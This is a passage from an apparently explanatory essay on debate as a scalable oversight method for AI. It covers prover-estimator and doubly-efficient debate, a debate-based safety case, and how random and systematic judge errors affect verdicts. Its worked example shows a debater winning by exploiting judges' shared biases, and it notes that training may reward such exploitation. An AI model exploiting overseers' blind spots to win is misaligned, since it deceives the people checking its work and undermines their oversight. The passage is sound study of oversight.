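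Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean to check the mathematical parts of an argument and prover-estimator debate to handle the less precise ones. This would suit a scientific paper that combines many measurements with a long calculation. It would not suit a contract, because whether a clause is fair or clear is a matter of human judgement, yet one misplaced comma could change who pays. The parties would still need somebody to go through every clause, as Bob does in doubly-efficient debate.

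Whether a long policy argument can be checked often depends more on how far the benefits exceed the costs than on the argument's length. Suppose a project costs $100 million and has 30 benefits, each estimated at $10 million. At least 20 of them would have to be worthless for the project not to make a profit, so if it is unprofitable, checking one benefit at random finds a bad estimate at least two times in three. With only 11 such benefits, one bad estimate is enough to eliminate the profit, and the chance of finding it can fall to 1 in 11.

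Somebody must still be able to judge the individual estimates, which may be forecasts for decades ahead. Many policy disputes are also about values. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline how a company could argue that an AI system trained through debate is safe to use for research inside the company, but they exclude questions that involve value judgements. Even for that research, they expect some truths to be hard to defend step by step, such as a researcher's sense of which projects are promising.

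### When the judge is wrong

Under these rules, an ideal debate reaches the verdict the judge would have reached by checking everything, but with less work. If that verdict would have been wrong, the debate's verdict will be wrong too.

Occasional random errors by judges are manageable. If judges mistakenly reject 1% of true claims, an honest Alice who has to win all 292 debates will succeed only 5% of the time. But if five people judge each final claim independently and the majority decides, she will succeed 99.7% of the time. Buhl and colleagues similarly expect random errors to average out over training. They are concerned instead about systematic errors, such as those caused by a bias or an emotional reaction that many judges share.

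Suppose judges always accept papers with impressive but meaningless equations, and 17 of the 99 papers have them. Alice says these 17 support her claim, along with the 49 that really do. She will never lose, even after a million debates, although the judges are right about the other 82 papers. Asking more people with the same weakness will not help. The wide gap between 49 and the 66 she claims offers some protection. If only ten papers had such equations, Alice would need at least seven other lies to reach 66, and Bob would catch one of those in about 11% of single-level debates. If she needed only one lie, a single bad paper that fooled the judges would be enough.

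Training can make systematic errors more damaging, because a speaker rewarded for winning may learn to exploit them. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* expects the remaining mistakes in AI research to be concentrated among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn in *Confirmation Bias* that people's tendency to favour what they already believe may also cause shared errors.

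*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* argues that reliability despite such errors has to come from the overall checking procedure, including when it consults people and how it trains the judges, and that debate only speeds this procedure up. Buhl and colleagues suggest giving judges better tools, choosing them more carefully, and letting debaters block kinds of claims people are likely to misjudge. They also point out that prover-estimator debate lacks cross-examination, so a word could change its meaning between sub-claims without the judge noticing.

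Researchers could look for judges' weaknesses by comparing their verdicts with known answers, for example in mathematics. But the same judges may make different mistakes on questions about research strategy or policy, which often have no known answers.
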